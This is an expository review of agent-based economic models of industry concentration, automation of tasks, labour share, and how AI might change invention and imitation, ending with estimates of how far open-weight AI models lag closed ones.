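In the long run, a laggard under Cournot competition keeps a stable share as long as its costs are below the price, whereas under the K+S rule a firm that is always less competitive than average keeps shrinking. Under that rule, firms raise their markups as they gain market share, which raises their prices, slows their growth and works against a complete takeover. A firm's costs depend on which machines it has bought. Firms compare machines by price and by the labour costs of using them, and a buyer's own abilities don't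 limit which ones it can use.

### Unequal access to new machines

Terranova and Turco (2022) removed that last assumption in *Concentration, stagnation and inequality*. Their model has 2,000 workers, 200 consumer-goods firms and 20 machine makers. A buyer needs technical knowledge to use an advanced machine well, and it builds that knowledge through its own research and by absorbing some of what other firms learn. Firms spend a share of their profits on research, so more profitable firms accumulate knowledge faster.

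The knowledge gap is the difference between how advanced a machine is and how much the buyer knows, with both rescaled so that the lowest value in the economy is 0 and the highest is 1. If the buyer knows enough, the machine works at full productivity. If not, the buyer gets only a fraction of it:

fraction = 2 ÷ (1 + exp(3 × gap^1.5))

A gap of 0.25 leaves 81% of the machine's productivity, a gap of 0.5 leaves 51%, and a gap of 1 leaves 9%. A firm with little knowledge may therefore do better with an old machine than with a new one. Because of the rescaling, at least one firm is always at 0, even if all firms know nearly the same amount, so the model always contains some firms that can't use the best machines.

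Firms also gain or lose market share through their prices. Each household compares its usual seller with two others and may switch to the cheapest. A firm raises its markup by a small random percentage if its market share is above average and still growing, and cuts it if its share is falling or below average.

In every run, a few knowledgeable firms soon bought better machines, cut their costs and took over much of the market. If machine makers could copy one another, their machines became similar. A firm with little knowledge then lost almost nothing by buying a less advanced machine, and the leaders' advantage faded. Terranova and Turco compared this with an economy in which machine makers spent their whole research budget on innovation rather than imitation, as they might under strict patents. The table shows averages over 25 runs of 1,000 periods each.

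| | Machine makers can copy | No copying |
|---|---|---|
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index (maximum 10,000) | 128 | 1,738 |
| Average markup | 6% | 181% |
| Profit share | 14.5% | 57% |
| Growth per period | 0.33% | 0.17% |
| Unemployment | 4.3% | 10.7% |

It would take 78 equal firms to produce an index of 128, but fewer than six to produce 1,738. The concentration arises because newcomers and laggards cannot use the machines they would need to catch up. A shortage of entrants plays no part, since a new firm replaces each bankrupt one and both economies always had 200 consumer-goods firms.

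The direction of the effect is more credible than its size. The simulated markup of 181% is far above the 61% that De Loecker and colleagues estimated for the United States, and it varied widely between runs. The economy without copying is best treated as an extreme case.

Terranova and Turco also increased competition for customers by letting households compare up to seven sellers instead of three. Where machine makers could copy one another, both concentration and output rose, because customers moved to the most productive firms. Without copying, concentration rose a little and output fell slightly. Firms also changed places in the market-share ranking less often than in the economy with copying. They interpret this to mean that high concentration can be good for growth if the leaders keep changing, but does harm when the same firms stay on top.

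### When weaker copying is not enough

Delli Gatti, Terranova and Turco (2023), in *Mind the Knowledge Gap!*, a working paper from the Munich-based CESifo research network, extended the same agent-based model to explain declining business dynamism. They halved the number of agents, to 1,000 workers, 100 consumer-goods firms and 10 machine makers, and set the parameters to resemble the US economy before 1980. At the simulated year 1980, they then changed four of them:

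- Machine makers became worse at copying one another.
- The technological distance between machine makers became a bigger obstacle to copying.
- Buyers' choice of machine came to depend more on its productivity for them and its price, and less on chance.
- A given knowledge gap cost buyers more. A firm with the largest possible gap used to get 54% of a machine's productivity, and now got 9%.

In the simulation, the market share of the four largest firms rose from 7.7% to 17.3%, the labour share fell from 78.0% to 74.1%, and growth fell from 4.0% to 2.3% a year. Delli Gatti and colleagues compare these results with US data, in which concentration rose from 38% to 43.5%, the labour share fell from 75.4% to 70.9%, and growth fell from 3.8% to 2.65%. Simulated concentration is much too low, which they attribute to the fixed number of firms. The model reproduces six of the ten facts. It can't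 explain falling entry, because a new firm appears only when an old one fails, and more firms fail after 1980 in the simulation.

Akcigit and Ates argued that a slower spread of knowledge could account for most of the ten facts. Delli Gatti and colleagues made only one change, in three settings: they made it harder for machine makers to copy one another. When buyers chose machines almost at random and knowledge gaps did them little harm, not much changed. When buyers chose carefully but gaps still did little harm, growth rose because most of them bought the best machine. Only when buyers chose carefully and gaps did a lot of harm did the productivity gap widen, concentration rise and growth fall. In this model, dynamism declines only if new techniques become harder to use as well as to copy.

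This fits the results of the 2022 model, in which buyers already chose machines carefully and lost most of a machine's productivity when gaps were large, so stopping imitation was enough to entrench the leaders. The disagreement with Akcigit and Ates is also partly about definitions, because their model has a single parameter for the spread of knowledge, while this model separates copying a machine from being able to run it.

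The paper gives the machine makers' copying capability before 1980 as 0.3 in one table and 1.8 in another. The drop to 0.01 is much larger from 1.8, so the starting value needs checking before anyone reuses the model.

Delli Gatti and colleagues then added patents, which block copying for a set time and block rival inventions of similar productivity. Longer and broader patents widened the productivity gap, raised concentration and markups, and lowered the labour share. Short, narrow patents could raise growth if firms patented mainly their best inventions, which became free to copy once the patents expired. But the effect on concentration was small. The index stayed between about 0.013 and 0.0145, compared with 0.01 for an industry of 100 equal firms.

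### Market size, fixed costs and potential entrants

These models leave out fixed costs, such as rent, which are a common reason for concentration. Chang (2007), in *Non-Equilibrium Industry Dynamics with Knowledge-Based Competition*, simulated a single industry with fixed costs and varied them along with the size of the market and the number of potential entrants.

In this model, a technique consists of 16 activities, each of which a firm can perform in one of two ways. How well one choice works depends on some of the others, so a firm that changes one activity at a time can get stuck with a technique that no single change would improve. Firms search by trying a change of their own or by copying one activity from a profitable rival. They compete by choosing quantities, as in Mellacher's model, but they know their rivals' costs and don't need to forecast.

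Ten potential entrants appear each period with randomly chosen techniques, and each enters if it is at least as efficient as the worst current producer. A firm leaves when its losses have used up its starting funds. In the baseline, the number of firms rises for about ten periods, falls sharply as the inefficient ones run out of money, and settles after about fifty periods, at about 27 firms in one typical run. Economists call this pattern a shakeout, and it has occurred in many real industries, including American tyre-making, where the number of producers peaked at 275 in 1922.

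Entry dwindles in this model too, although it has no distance penalty. Incumbents keep improving while newcomers keep drawing from the same set of techniques, so a random draw is less and less likely to match even the worst incumbent. Mellacher's entrants face the same difficulty because they always start from the original technique. In K+S, new machine makers instead start with a fraction of the best current technology, so their starting point improves as technology does. Whether newcomers can still enter a mature industry therefore depends heavily on the technology they are assumed to start with.

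Chang also found that the number of firms can fall without a rise in concentration. On average over 1,000 runs, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index stayed flat between periods 10 and 100, while many firms left. Those firms were inefficient and had small market shares, which add almost nothing to the index once squared.

A larger market and a larger pool of potential entrants both led to more entries, more exits and more survivors in the long run. Turnover also rose when firms started with less money, and when they searched less often for improvements, probably because newcomers could then match them more easily.

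Higher fixed costs led to more exits and fewer survivors because the market could support fewer firms. For example, if m identical firms can make each unit for 30, and buyers would pay at most 200 for the first unit, each firm earns (170 ÷ (m + 1))² before fixed costs. The market can then support 37 firms with a fixed cost of 20, which is Chang's baseline, but only 25 with a fixed cost of 40. Fixed costs had no consistent effect on the number of entries, however, because entrants in this model compare their efficiency with that of the worst incumbent and don't consider whether they will make a profit.

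## Adding automation of production tasks

In Mellacher's model and in K+S, a firm must hire people to produce anything, however good its technique. Models of automation usually divide production into tasks instead, and the firm assigns each task to a person or a machine.

### Choosing where machines stop and workers start

Dawid and Neugart simulate a single industry in which every firm has to carry out the same 11 tasks each quarter. The tasks have numbers from 10 to 20, and a higher number means a more demanding task. What a task yields depends on its number and on who does it:

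worker's output = 1.22 + 0.024 × task number

machine's output = 1.44 + 0.005 × task number

A machine produces slightly more than a worker at task 10 (1.49 against 1.46) and clearly less at task 20 (1.54 against 1.70). The worker's output assumes enough skill for the task. A worker with a skill level of 15 produces only 1.58 on any task above 15, but gains one level for each quarter spent on such a task.

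The firm's total output is the 11 results multiplied together, so a 5% improvement on any one task raises total output by 5%. Using a worker instead of a machine adds 4.3% on task 15, 5.5% on task 16 and 10.4% on task 20. Since a worker also costs more, the firm has to decide at which task the extra output starts to pay. For every possible cut-off, it calculates:

expected profit = price × output − machine rent × number of machines − wages

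The firm uses last quarter's prices and wages to calculate its profit at each possible cut-off, with machines doing all tasks below the cut-off and workers doing the rest. It picks the cut-off with the highest profit. Suppose the firm earns 60 a quarter, a machine rents for 4 and a worker costs 7. A worker then has to add at least 3 more to revenue than a machine would. The extra revenue is about 3.1 on task 16 but only about 2.6 on task 15, so the cut-off is 16.

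The firm then dismisses any workers it has on tasks below the cut-off and advertises the vacancies above it. Each unemployed worker applies for two jobs. The wage is halfway between the least the applicant would accept and the most the firm could pay before a machine became the better choice. If the firm can't fill a vacancy, it rents a machine for that task instead.

Dawid and Neugart's simulated industry has 300 workers and starts with 25 firms. In the version that allows entry, a new firm may appear whenever average profits are positive, and a loss-making firm may leave when they are negative. Across 50 runs, the number of firms rose to 39, at which point profits had fallen to zero. By then nearly all firms used machines for tasks 10 to 15 and workers for tasks 16 to 20, although each had chosen its cut-off separately. That left about 105 workers without a job in the industry, though Dawid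 and Neugart note that these workers could be employed elsewhere.

Dawid and Neugart chose the productivity figures and the supply of machines to give labour about 60% of income, so the fact that its share settled at about 62% is not a finding. They also chose the starting number of firms so that profits would be about 20% of sales, and a quit rate of 2.5% a quarter so that a job would last about ten years, as it does in rich countries.

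The printed formula for the machine rent needs checking before anyone reuses the model. With the listed parameters, the rent equals 3 plus the number of machines in use, or 237 when 39 firms rent six each. Average wages in the simulations are roughly between 5 and 10. If each firm has five workers, six machines and no profits, a labour share of 62% means that a worker costs about twice as much as a machine, so the rent should be near 4. The program probably scales the number of machines.

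### Better machines and better workers

After 400 quarters, Dawid and Neugart change the technology once, for all firms, and measure the effects 100 quarters later. They try four changes:

- Machines become about 2% more productive at each task, which they call deepening of automation.
- Workers become about 2% more productive at each task.
- Both happen at once.
- Task 10 disappears and a more demanding task 21 takes its place.

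The first two changes each raise the productivity of the tasks they affect by the same amount, but their effects on the firm differ. Suppose a firm uses machines for tasks 10 to 14 and workers for tasks 15 to 20. Better machines raise its output by 10.5%, because the 2% gain compounds across five tasks. They also make a machine more cost-effective than the worker on task 15. If the firm replaces that worker with a machine, the total gain falls to 8.1%, because the worker was still more productive, but the firm saves the difference between the wage and the machine's rent. Better workers raise output by 12.1%. If the firm then moves task 14 from a machine to a worker, the gain rises to 17.9%, but its costs also rise.

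Households spend a fixed sum on the industry, so higher output lowers the price and leaves total revenue unchanged. Profits can therefore rise only if costs fall. When Dawid and Neugart blocked entry and kept the number of firms at 25, better machines raised profits and lowered the labour share, and better workers did the opposite. When both improved, these effects roughly cancelled out. The new task raised the labour share and lowered profits. The size of its effects can't be compared with those of better machines or workers, since swapping a machine on task 10 for a skilled worker on task 21 raises a firm's output by almost 16%.

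Allowing entry changed the effect on wages. The table compares the first two changes. The real wage is the wage divided by the price of the product.

| | Better machines | Better workers |
|---|---|---|
| Output, entry blocked | Rises | Rises more |
| Real wage, entry blocked | Falls slightly | Rises |
| Number of firms, entry open | Rises | Falls |
| Output, entry open | Rises more | Rises |
| Real wage, entry open | Rises | Rises more |

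When firms can enter the market freely, the profits from better machines attract new ones, and their output lowers the price. Nominal wages still fall, but the price falls further. Dawid and Neugart conclude that lowering barriers to entry can protect workers from a fall in real wages.

They also ran the model with workers divided by education. The more educated 30% could learn any task, and the rest could not do tasks above task 18. When new firms could not enter, better machines reduced employment in both groups, and more so among the less educated, who had fewer tasks to move to. Yet the less educated workers' average wage rose relative to that of the more educated, because those who kept their jobs were doing the better-paid tasks. Relative wages therefore did not reflect the less educated workers' larger job losses. When new firms could enter, they needed people for their most demanding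 tasks, and employment among the more educated rose slightly.

Differences in what firms offered workers had less effect on the economy as a whole. Half the simulated firms offered workers a quarter of the gain from hiring them instead of using a machine, and the other half offered three-quarters. Output and the labour share hardly changed, but the low-paying firms made roughly ten times the profit of the others. When new firms could enter, the low-paying firms eventually drove out the others.

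The fixed budget rules out two effects of automation on demand. Job losses don't reduce the industry's sales, because the model returns all profits and machine income to households, which spend everything. A lower price also can't draw spending away from other industries. If buyers responded more strongly to price, better machines would raise the industry's revenue and therefore its demand for workers, so the simulated fall in the labour share would probably be smaller.

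The model is also of little use for studying whether automation entrenches leading firms, because every firm carries out each task once a quarter and can't grow, no firm does research, and new technology reaches all firms at once. Firms are nearly equal in size, so the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is only about 0.04 for 25 firms and 0.026 for 39.

### Firms that choose what to invent

*Innovation and Employment* (Neves, Campos and Silva, 2019) models firms that choose between creating work for people and automating it. Each of the 100 firms performs ten tasks to make one unit of output, and a person or a robot can do one task once per period. A firm whose product is worth less than a threshold looks for a more valuable task to add (product innovation). The others mostly try to automate a task they already perform (process innovation). New tasks always start out as human work. About 46% of tasks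 can ever be automated, a figure based on McKinsey Global Institute estimates for the American economy.

Neves and colleagues ran the model 450 times with different parameter values. The share of firms that pursued new tasks had a clear effect on employment, while R&D spending and expected growth had no detectable effect. With the threshold set so that about a quarter of firms pursued product innovation, employment settled at around 60% and the wage share at around 57%. When three-quarters did, the figures were 75% and 70%. They suggest that governments could protect jobs by favouring product innovation over process innovation.

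Employment and the wage share are almost the same result, however. The model sets the labour force equal to the number of tasks performed by people or robots, so the employment rate is the proportion of tasks that people do. The wage is the employment rate times the average value a worker produces, net of robot costs. If people do 60% of the tasks, they receive about 60% of what remains after robot costs, close to the 57% in the simulation.

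The model has no demand side. Firms sell every unit in the period they make it, and all firms sell the same quantity, so a falling wage share can't reduce sales and a firm that automates can't win customers from its rivals. Neves and colleagues list the lack of a demand side among the model's limitations, along with the assumption that people do every new task first. The benefit of product innovation comes from that assumption, which would fail if AI could perform new tasks as soon as firms thought of them.

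### New industries that need more workers

K+S models can represent both the jobs that automation destroys and the spending that creates new ones. *Technological paradigms, labour creation and destruction in a multi-sector agent-based model* (Dosi, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) extends them to an economy in which industries appear and disappear. The simulated economy starts with 250,000 workers, 20 machine makers, five industries making basic goods and one making luxury goods.

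Machine makers improve their products in small steps, much as in the 2010 model. A new generation of machines also becomes possible with a probability of about 3% per period. It is up to 10% more productive for its users than the best existing machine, but costs more to build. Few machine makers take it up at first (about 2% in an average period), but a successful generation then spreads quickly.

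A new generation of machines can also lead to a new luxury industry once it is in use. This is more likely if the machines are much better than those that led to the last such industry. New basic industries appear at random, mostly to replace those that have disappeared.

Products differ in complexity, which is the number of production stages they need. Each stage takes workers and machines, so for workers of average skill:

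workers needed = output × complexity ÷ productivity of the machines

Better machines reduce the number of workers needed per unit, and more complex products increase it. The parameters make the second effect much stronger. A new luxury product has on average at least two-thirds more stages than existing luxury goods, and a new basic product at least a third more than existing basic goods. The random draw can add stages but never remove them. If machines become 10% more productive and a new luxury product has two-thirds more stages than an old one, each unit of the new product still takes about 52% more workers than a unit of the old one did before the machines improved.

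People spend their income up to the median on basic goods and save the rest until they can afford a luxury good. As the economy grows, the share of spending on basic goods falls, and demand moves towards the products that need the most labour.

Dosi and colleagues assume a labour market they call Fordist, modelled on the arrangements common in rich countries between the Second World War and the 1970s. Wages rise in step with the economy's average productivity, and firms dismiss workers only when they are losing money. According to the text, the pass-through to wages from national productivity and from the firm's own productivity must add up to no more than 1, but the parameter table gives 1.0 and 0.5. Anyone rebuilding the model has to find out which is right.

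Over 100 runs, unemployment averaged 7.3% and output grew by 2.6% per period. Dosi and colleagues conclude that job creation and destruction stay in balance when wages follow productivity and more complex goods, which people buy more of as they get richer, arrive steadily. They limit this conclusion to the period before the 1980s, and both conditions have weakened since then.

Their evidence for it is weaker than the average suggests. They report no episode of deep technological unemployment, yet their results table shows a maximum unemployment rate of 54.9%. They also find a correlation of 0.04 between labour demand and productivity in the consumer-goods industries. They read this as a sign that lower prices and higher wages offset the jobs lost, but a figure so close to zero is weak support. They ran only the Fordist version, so the claim that wages and complexity decide the balance comes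 from the structure of the model. They leave the direct test, switching off each factor in turn, to future work.

Of the models here that replace workers with machines, the multi-sector model has the fullest account of demand. Its consumers are workers, who live on wages, bonuses and unemployment benefit, while firms keep most of the profits to pay for machines and repay debts. When income shifts from wages to profits, workers buy fewer consumer goods, and sales fall unless firms invest the extra profits. In Dawid and Neugart's model, the same shift leaves spending unchanged. Automation is therefore more likely to cause a slump in the multi-sector model, which depends more on its wage rule to prevent one.

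The assumption about complexity matters most for AI. Cars and washing machines needed more labour than bread, but a new software product may need very little. If new products needed fewer stages than old ones, the mechanism that creates jobs in this model would start to eliminate them. Dosi and colleagues identify falling complexity as a possible route to a jobless future.

### Separating robots from a rent on AI

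Wossnig's *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* separates types of automation by whether their owners can earn a lasting profit. Anyone can buy a robot, so competition pushes the return on robots down to an ordinary level. But few companies own a leading AI model, so those that do can charge more than it costs to run. Economists call this extra income a rent.

The simulated economy has 2,000 households and runs for 600 periods. Half the workforce does routine work alongside robots, and the other half does cognitive work alongside AI. Machines start with a 50% share of the tasks in each half. The share then rises to about 95% for robots and 99% for AI, on a schedule that Wossnig sets in advance. The owner of the AI takes 25% of the value that the cognitive half produces. In the main case, the owner is foreign and collects this share as a licence fee.

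The 25% is an assumption that Wossnig bases loosely on De Loecker and colleagues' estimates of American markups. He calls it illustrative because the leading AI companies were still making losses. The size of the rent follows almost directly from this assumption. The cognitive half accounts for roughly half of output, and a quarter of that is about 12.5% of output, close to the 13% in the simulation.

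The simulation also models how the foreign owner uses the rent. If untaxed, the owner reinvests it in the country and ends up with 69% of the country's capital. The table compares results under different taxes, each averaged over five runs.

| Policy | Revenue, % of output | Capital owned abroad |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | 0 | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7 | 51% |
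| 30% tax on licence fees leaving the country, paid out to households | 4.0 | 40% |

A robot tax is easy to collect but does not capture the rent. Ordinary corporate tax does not capture it either, because firms deduct the licence fee as a cost. This ranking held when Wossnig varied the owner's share between 10% and 40%. The ownership figures are less robust because they assume that the foreign owner can spend the rent only on the country's capital. If the owner takes all of it home as goods, foreign ownership falls to zero, but output drops to about 70% of its former level because less money goes into investment.

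Despite the title, this is not a Schumpeterian model. The agents are households, and a single representative firm does all the producing. No firm invents, copies, enters or fails. Wossnig represents competition between AI providers as a number between 0 and 1 that the modeller sets. Raising it shrinks the rent, and foreign ownership falls from 69% towards zero. The labour share hardly moves, because the money goes back to the owners of capital as well as to workers. The model can show how a dominant AI company would affect a country's wealth, but not whether the company would stay dominant, because the modeller sets the level of competition.

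The labour share depends mostly on how many new tasks appear for people. It settles at about 40% if none do and at about 60% if new tasks largely offset automation. Wossnig adds unemployment afterwards as an accounting step, counting some of the displaced workers as jobless instead of lowering everyone's pay, and output stays the same. With balanced assumptions, the unemployment rate is between 10% and 20%, but it moves by more than 20 percentage points across the plausible range of one parameter, the fraction of displaced work that becomes joblessness.

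The economy always produces as much as it can, and whatever households save becomes investment, so a drop in spending by displaced workers can't cause a recession. Workers save less of their income than owners of capital do, so when new tasks raise the labour share, investment falls and output ends up lower. In K+S, the same shift would give more money to the people who buy consumer goods.

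## Representing AI that speeds up invention or copying

AI can change how firms do research as well as how they produce. An economist could represent this in Mellacher's model in several ways:

- AI helps researchers find new techniques more often, which raises the invention capability.
- AI leads to bigger improvements, which raises sigma, the spread of the productivity draw.
- AI does the work of research staff.
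- AI makes it easier to work out how a rival does things, which raises the imitation capability.
- Good AI needs data and computing power that only the leaders hold, which raises the distance penalty on copying.

Some of these changes help the leading firms and others help their followers.

### Doubling one parameter at a time

Suppose two firms are the same size, but the follower is 5% less productive than the leader. Because the copying penalty grows with the absolute productivity gap, the follower stops catching up on average once the leader's productivity passes a certain level. The table gives that level for each change. Productivity starts at 1, and a higher level is better for the follower.

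| | Two firms with 100 workers | Two firms with 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted values | 2.2 | 89 |
| Invention capability doubled | 1.7 | about 1,600 |
| Sigma doubled | 1.0 | 45 |
| Imitation capability doubled | 4.6 | 179 |
| Both capabilities doubled | 3.5 | about 3,200 |
| Distance penalty doubled | 1.1 | 45 |

These numbers are derived from Mellacher's equations, not from simulations. They leave out sales, entry and changes in firm size, so they are a guide only to the direction of each effect.

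A higher sigma favours leaders. Doubling it doubles both firms' gains from inventing, and therefore the leader's advantage, but doesn't change the chance of copying. This fits the 2021 simulations, in which concentration rose with sigma.

A higher distance penalty also favours leaders. At the baseline's post-1980 growth rate, productivity doubles in 32 years, so doubling the penalty would in effect make every industry 32 years more mature immediately.

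The effect of a higher invention capability depends on firm size. When each firm has 100 workers, doubling the capability raises the leader's chance of inventing in a quarter from 44% to 69% and the follower's from 25% to 44%, so the leader pulls further ahead. When each has 1,000 workers, the leader already invents in nearly every quarter and gains almost nothing, while the follower's chance rises from 95% to nearly 100%.

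An AI research assistant would probably help with inventing and copying alike. Doubling both capabilities favours the follower in both columns.

Mellacher's run without the distance penalty is the closest simulation of easier copying. Removing the penalty cut entrepreneurs' share of income in the final quarter from 19.5% to 5.6%. Markups and profits no longer rose after 1980, and the labour share no longer fell. But concentration still rose, and the productivity gap between leaders and laggards still widened. In this model, AI that spreads techniques more easily could leave workers with a much larger share of income without stopping the drift towards fewer, larger firms.

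Entrepreneurs would need much more help from AI than established followers would. Doubling their ability to copy would halve the average wait for a successful entry, but in an industry whose leader has reached a productivity of 10, one entrepreneur would still need more than 50 years on average. AI would have to make entrepreneurs about 84 times better at copying for entry there to be as easy as in a four-year-old industry.

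AI could also help entrepreneurs without any copying, by making new kinds of products possible. Mellacher simulated faster growth in technological opportunities by raising the quarterly chance that each side of the grid of potential industries expands from 0.8% to 1.2%. The average number of industries at the end of the simulations rose from 112 to 120, and the model still reproduced all ten facts about declining dynamism.

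### More than one invention a quarter

The table's favorable results for large followers depend on limiting each firm to one productivity draw per quarter. A firm with 1,200 workers already succeeds in 97% of quarters, so even an AI that made every attempt succeed would add only about 3% to its gains from inventing. Raising the invention capability therefore can't represent an AI that makes research at large firms several times faster.

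An economist could study that case by letting firms have several ideas in a quarter and use all the good ones. The average number of draws would then be 0.3 times the number of inventors, with no ceiling. A leader with 1,000 workers would average 5.9 draws a quarter, and a follower with 100 workers would average 0.3.

Removing the ceiling reverses the result. Under the original rule, doubling the invention capability narrows the difference between the two firms' gains from inventing from 0.34% to 0.25% a quarter. Without the ceiling, it widens the difference from 2.6% to 5.1%. These last two figures are far too high for a real economy, so anyone using the rule without the ceiling would have to fit sigma again, but the difference would widen whatever the value of sigma. An economist who kept the original rule could easily mistake a result of the ceiling for a finding about AI.

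### Research without research staff

Replacing research staff with AI would have little direct effect on labour's share of income in Mellacher's model. Researchers are about 2% of a firm's workforce, so a firm that replaced them all would save at most 2% of its wage bill. The effect on competition could be much larger, depending on how much AI each firm gets.

If firms buy AI research in proportion to their size, this has the same effect as raising both capabilities. If they buy it in proportion to their revenue, as in the research rule of the K+S family, dominant firms get somewhat more AI per worker. A firm at the profit ceiling earns about 1.33 in revenue for every 1 it pays in wages, compared with about 1.09 for a firm with a tenth of the market, so it could buy about 22% more AI per worker.

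Most of the research advantage of size would disappear if AI researchers were so cheap that every firm could have the same number. If each firm had ten, with half of them working on inventions, a firm with 10 workers would invent in 78% of quarters instead of 3%, while a firm with 1,000 workers would go from 95% to 99%.

The equations can represent any of these cases. The modeller has to choose between them by judging whether the best AI will be scarce, because the model doesn't determine this.

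### Frequent small steps or rare large ones

*Distributional Effects of Technological Regime Changes* (Dawid and Hepp, 2021) compares more frequent machine improvements with bigger ones. It uses Eurace@Unibi, a large model from Bielefeld in which a single machine maker sells to 80 consumer-goods firms. Nobody in this version does research. The modellers set how fast the best available machine improves, and firms decide which machines to buy.

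In the baseline, eight new machines arrive over 20 years, each 2.5% more productive than the last. In the Frequency scenario, 24 arrive, each still 2.5% more productive than the last. In the Increment scenario, eight arrive, but each is about 7.7% more productive than the last. In both scenarios, the best machine after 20 years is 1.8 times as productive as at the start, compared with 1.2 times in the baseline. Innovation then returns to the baseline pace. Dawid and Hepp ran each scenario 40 times and followed the results for 40 years.

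Output and unemployment differed little between the two scenarios. Concentration rose in both and was still rising long after the 20 years of faster progress had ended, but it rose much more with large steps. Wage inequality also rose more with large steps. It peaked around year 35 at almost twice its level in the small-step (Frequency) scenario, then fell below the level with small steps by about year 47.

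These results arise because workers learn to use a machine on the job, and better-educated workers learn faster. Firms with many educated workers get more out of the best machines, so they buy them, become more productive, pay more and attract still more educated workers. Other firms have to raise their basic pay to fill vacancies, which raises their prices, so they lose customers. If the steps in quality between machines are small, a lagging firm can always buy one close to the best. When the steps are large, there are few machines to choose from and the second best is much worse, so the firms split into a productive group and a lagging one.

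Inequality eventually falls in the Increment scenario because the leading firms grow too large to fill all their jobs with highly educated workers. They start to hire people with less education, who then share in the high wages.

Dawid and Hepp also ran the model with the same general education for every worker. Concentration still rose at first but soon levelled off, the two groups of firms did not form, and the scenarios differed much less. If AI tools reduced the advantage of education in learning new techniques, this run would be a better guide to their effect than the main one.

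The results fit the derivation for sigma in that large steps favour leaders, but the cause is different. In Eurace@Unibi, leaders pull ahead by using machines that all firms can buy, whereas in Mellacher's model they pull ahead by inventing.

### Firms that compete in data and AI

Borsato and Lorentz (2022), in *Data production and the coevolving AI trajectories*, simulated the AI industry itself. Fifty identical firms compete for 5,000 periods. They sell generic data to customers who care about price and reliable supply, and specialised data to customers who also care about quality. They also sell their AI technology, but only the version before their latest one. Scientists build the AI, and firms that need more of them compete on pay and on what scientists can learn there.

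The market for generic data ended up with a handful of sellers, because a firm that gained customers also raised its markup and its wages, which helped its rivals compete. The market for specialised data became a monopoly, because the firm with the best quality earned the money to improve it further. One firm usually dominated the market for AI technology, but in many runs the dominant firm kept changing. Averaged over 50 runs, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index was about 0.18 for generic data, 0.94 for specialised data and 0.77 for AI.

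Borsato and Lorentz then varied how often innovations succeed and how large they are. The table shows the index for the generic-data and AI markets.

| Change | Generic data | AI technology |
|---|---|---|
| Success parameter raised from 0.3 to 1 | 0.07 to 0.18 | 0.69 to 0.77 |
| Spread of productivity draws raised from 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.17 to 0.42 | 0.78 to 0.92 |

Both changes increased concentration. Their sizes aren't comparable, so the table can't show which matters more, but more frequent innovation clearly did not help followers here. A firm's chance of success in this model depends on the proportion of its scientists who do research, not on their number. Large firms therefore don't reach a ceiling on that chance before small ones do, and a higher success rate doesn't close the gap as it can in Mellacher's model.

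Borsato and Lorentz conclude that differences in technology are not the main reason why the markets diverge, and they stress demand, public policy and the supply of scientists. But customers' preference for quality matters only if some firm can offer higher quality than its rivals. When they stopped quality from improving in one experiment, the index for specialised data fell from 0.94 to 0.18, the same as for generic data, which weakens their conclusion.

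Market concentration depended heavily on the supply of scientists. When spending on training produced fewer of them, the average market share in specialised data fell from 93% to 32%, and the market for generic data came close to full competition. A firm with a better product could not hire enough people to serve everyone, so it had to buy data from its rivals. AI that could replace scientists would remove this obstacle and let the leader take the whole market. Nobody tested this in the model, but it is a reason to expect automated research to lead to more concentration than the cheap-AI case above implies.

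### Firms that choose how ambitious to be

In the simulations above, the modeller fixes the typical size of an inventive step. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), which uses an equilibrium model rather than an agent-based one, lets firms choose it. Each research firm combines existing ideas and decides how far apart those ideas should be. Distant ideas are harder to combine but add more to knowledge when the combination works.

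AI does a share of the research tasks, which the modellers set. In their numerical version, the success rate is proportional to:

exp(−distance ÷ (1 + 2 × share of tasks done by AI))

Without AI, combining ideas at a distance of 1 succeeds 37% as often as combining neighbouring ones, and at a distance of 2 it succeeds 14% as often. If AI does 80% of the tasks, these rates rise to 68% and 46%. AI therefore helps most with ambitious projects, so one might expect firms to take on more of them.

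Competition works against this. A successful firm has a monopoly only until the next discovery, and AI makes all its rivals faster. A distant combination also creates more opportunities for others, so the firm that makes it expects to lose its monopoly sooner. In the baseline, firms choose more distant ideas as automation increases, until AI does about 80% of the tasks. Beyond that point, they choose closer ones. Knowledge still grows faster and faster, because discoveries become more frequent.

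With other parameter values, growth can slow too. Bazzichi and colleagues made distant discoveries more valuable and more useful to rivals, and let extra research firms add more to the pace of discovery. The distance of discoveries then peaked when AI did only about 25% of the tasks. The growth of knowledge peaked at about 70% and slowed with further automation.

They chose these values for illustration and did not fit them to data. In two of their checks, firms kept choosing more distant ideas all the way to full automation. One check assumed that distant discoveries gave rivals no extra opportunities, and the other assumed that research firms got in each other's way more. So the warning about heavily automated research depends on how much one firm's breakthrough helps the others.

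All the firms in this model choose the same distance, so it can't show whether leaders or followers gain. But it gives a reason to doubt that sigma would stay constant if AI raised the invention capability. An agent-based model in which each firm chooses its own sigma could show whether leaders, who have a monopoly to protect, choose differently from followers.

### What AI has done to research so far

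Bazzichi and colleagues report a study by Hao and others of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics studied shrank by 4.6%. In the model's terms, that looks like more draws and perhaps smaller steps. The link is loose because scientists who adopt AI may have been more productive anyway, and publishing a paper is not the same as raising a firm's productivity.

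AI doesn't always narrow research. A 2026 study by Hill and Stein found that after AlphaFold2 predicted the structures of proteins, basic research increased on proteins whose structures had been unknown, compared with those already mapped.

They cite evidence from drug development that AI helps most with moderately novel drugs, and that it helps firms with deep knowledge of the field more than others because those firms can spot its false leads. A modeller could represent this by raising the invention capability more for firms near the frontier, which would make AI favour leaders more than it appears to in the table of doubled parameters.

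### How far behind AI's followers are

Researchers can measure how long it takes AI developers who are behind to catch up. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, generally trail the best closed ones. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated the average lag at three months on its aggregate measure of capability. In May 2026, it put the average at four months for the period from January 2026. The two estimates are too close to establish a trend.

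The lag is longer for some abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities as of October 2026 and about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photos of furniture assembly. The British government's AI institute found a lag of four to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

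Followers staying within months of the leader is evidence against a very high distance penalty in this industry. However, they may be catching up through their own research, which would reflect their invention capability instead. The tests also measure what the models can do, not how many customers they win, so they don't capture the barriers, such as network effects, that Mellacher uses the penalty to represent.

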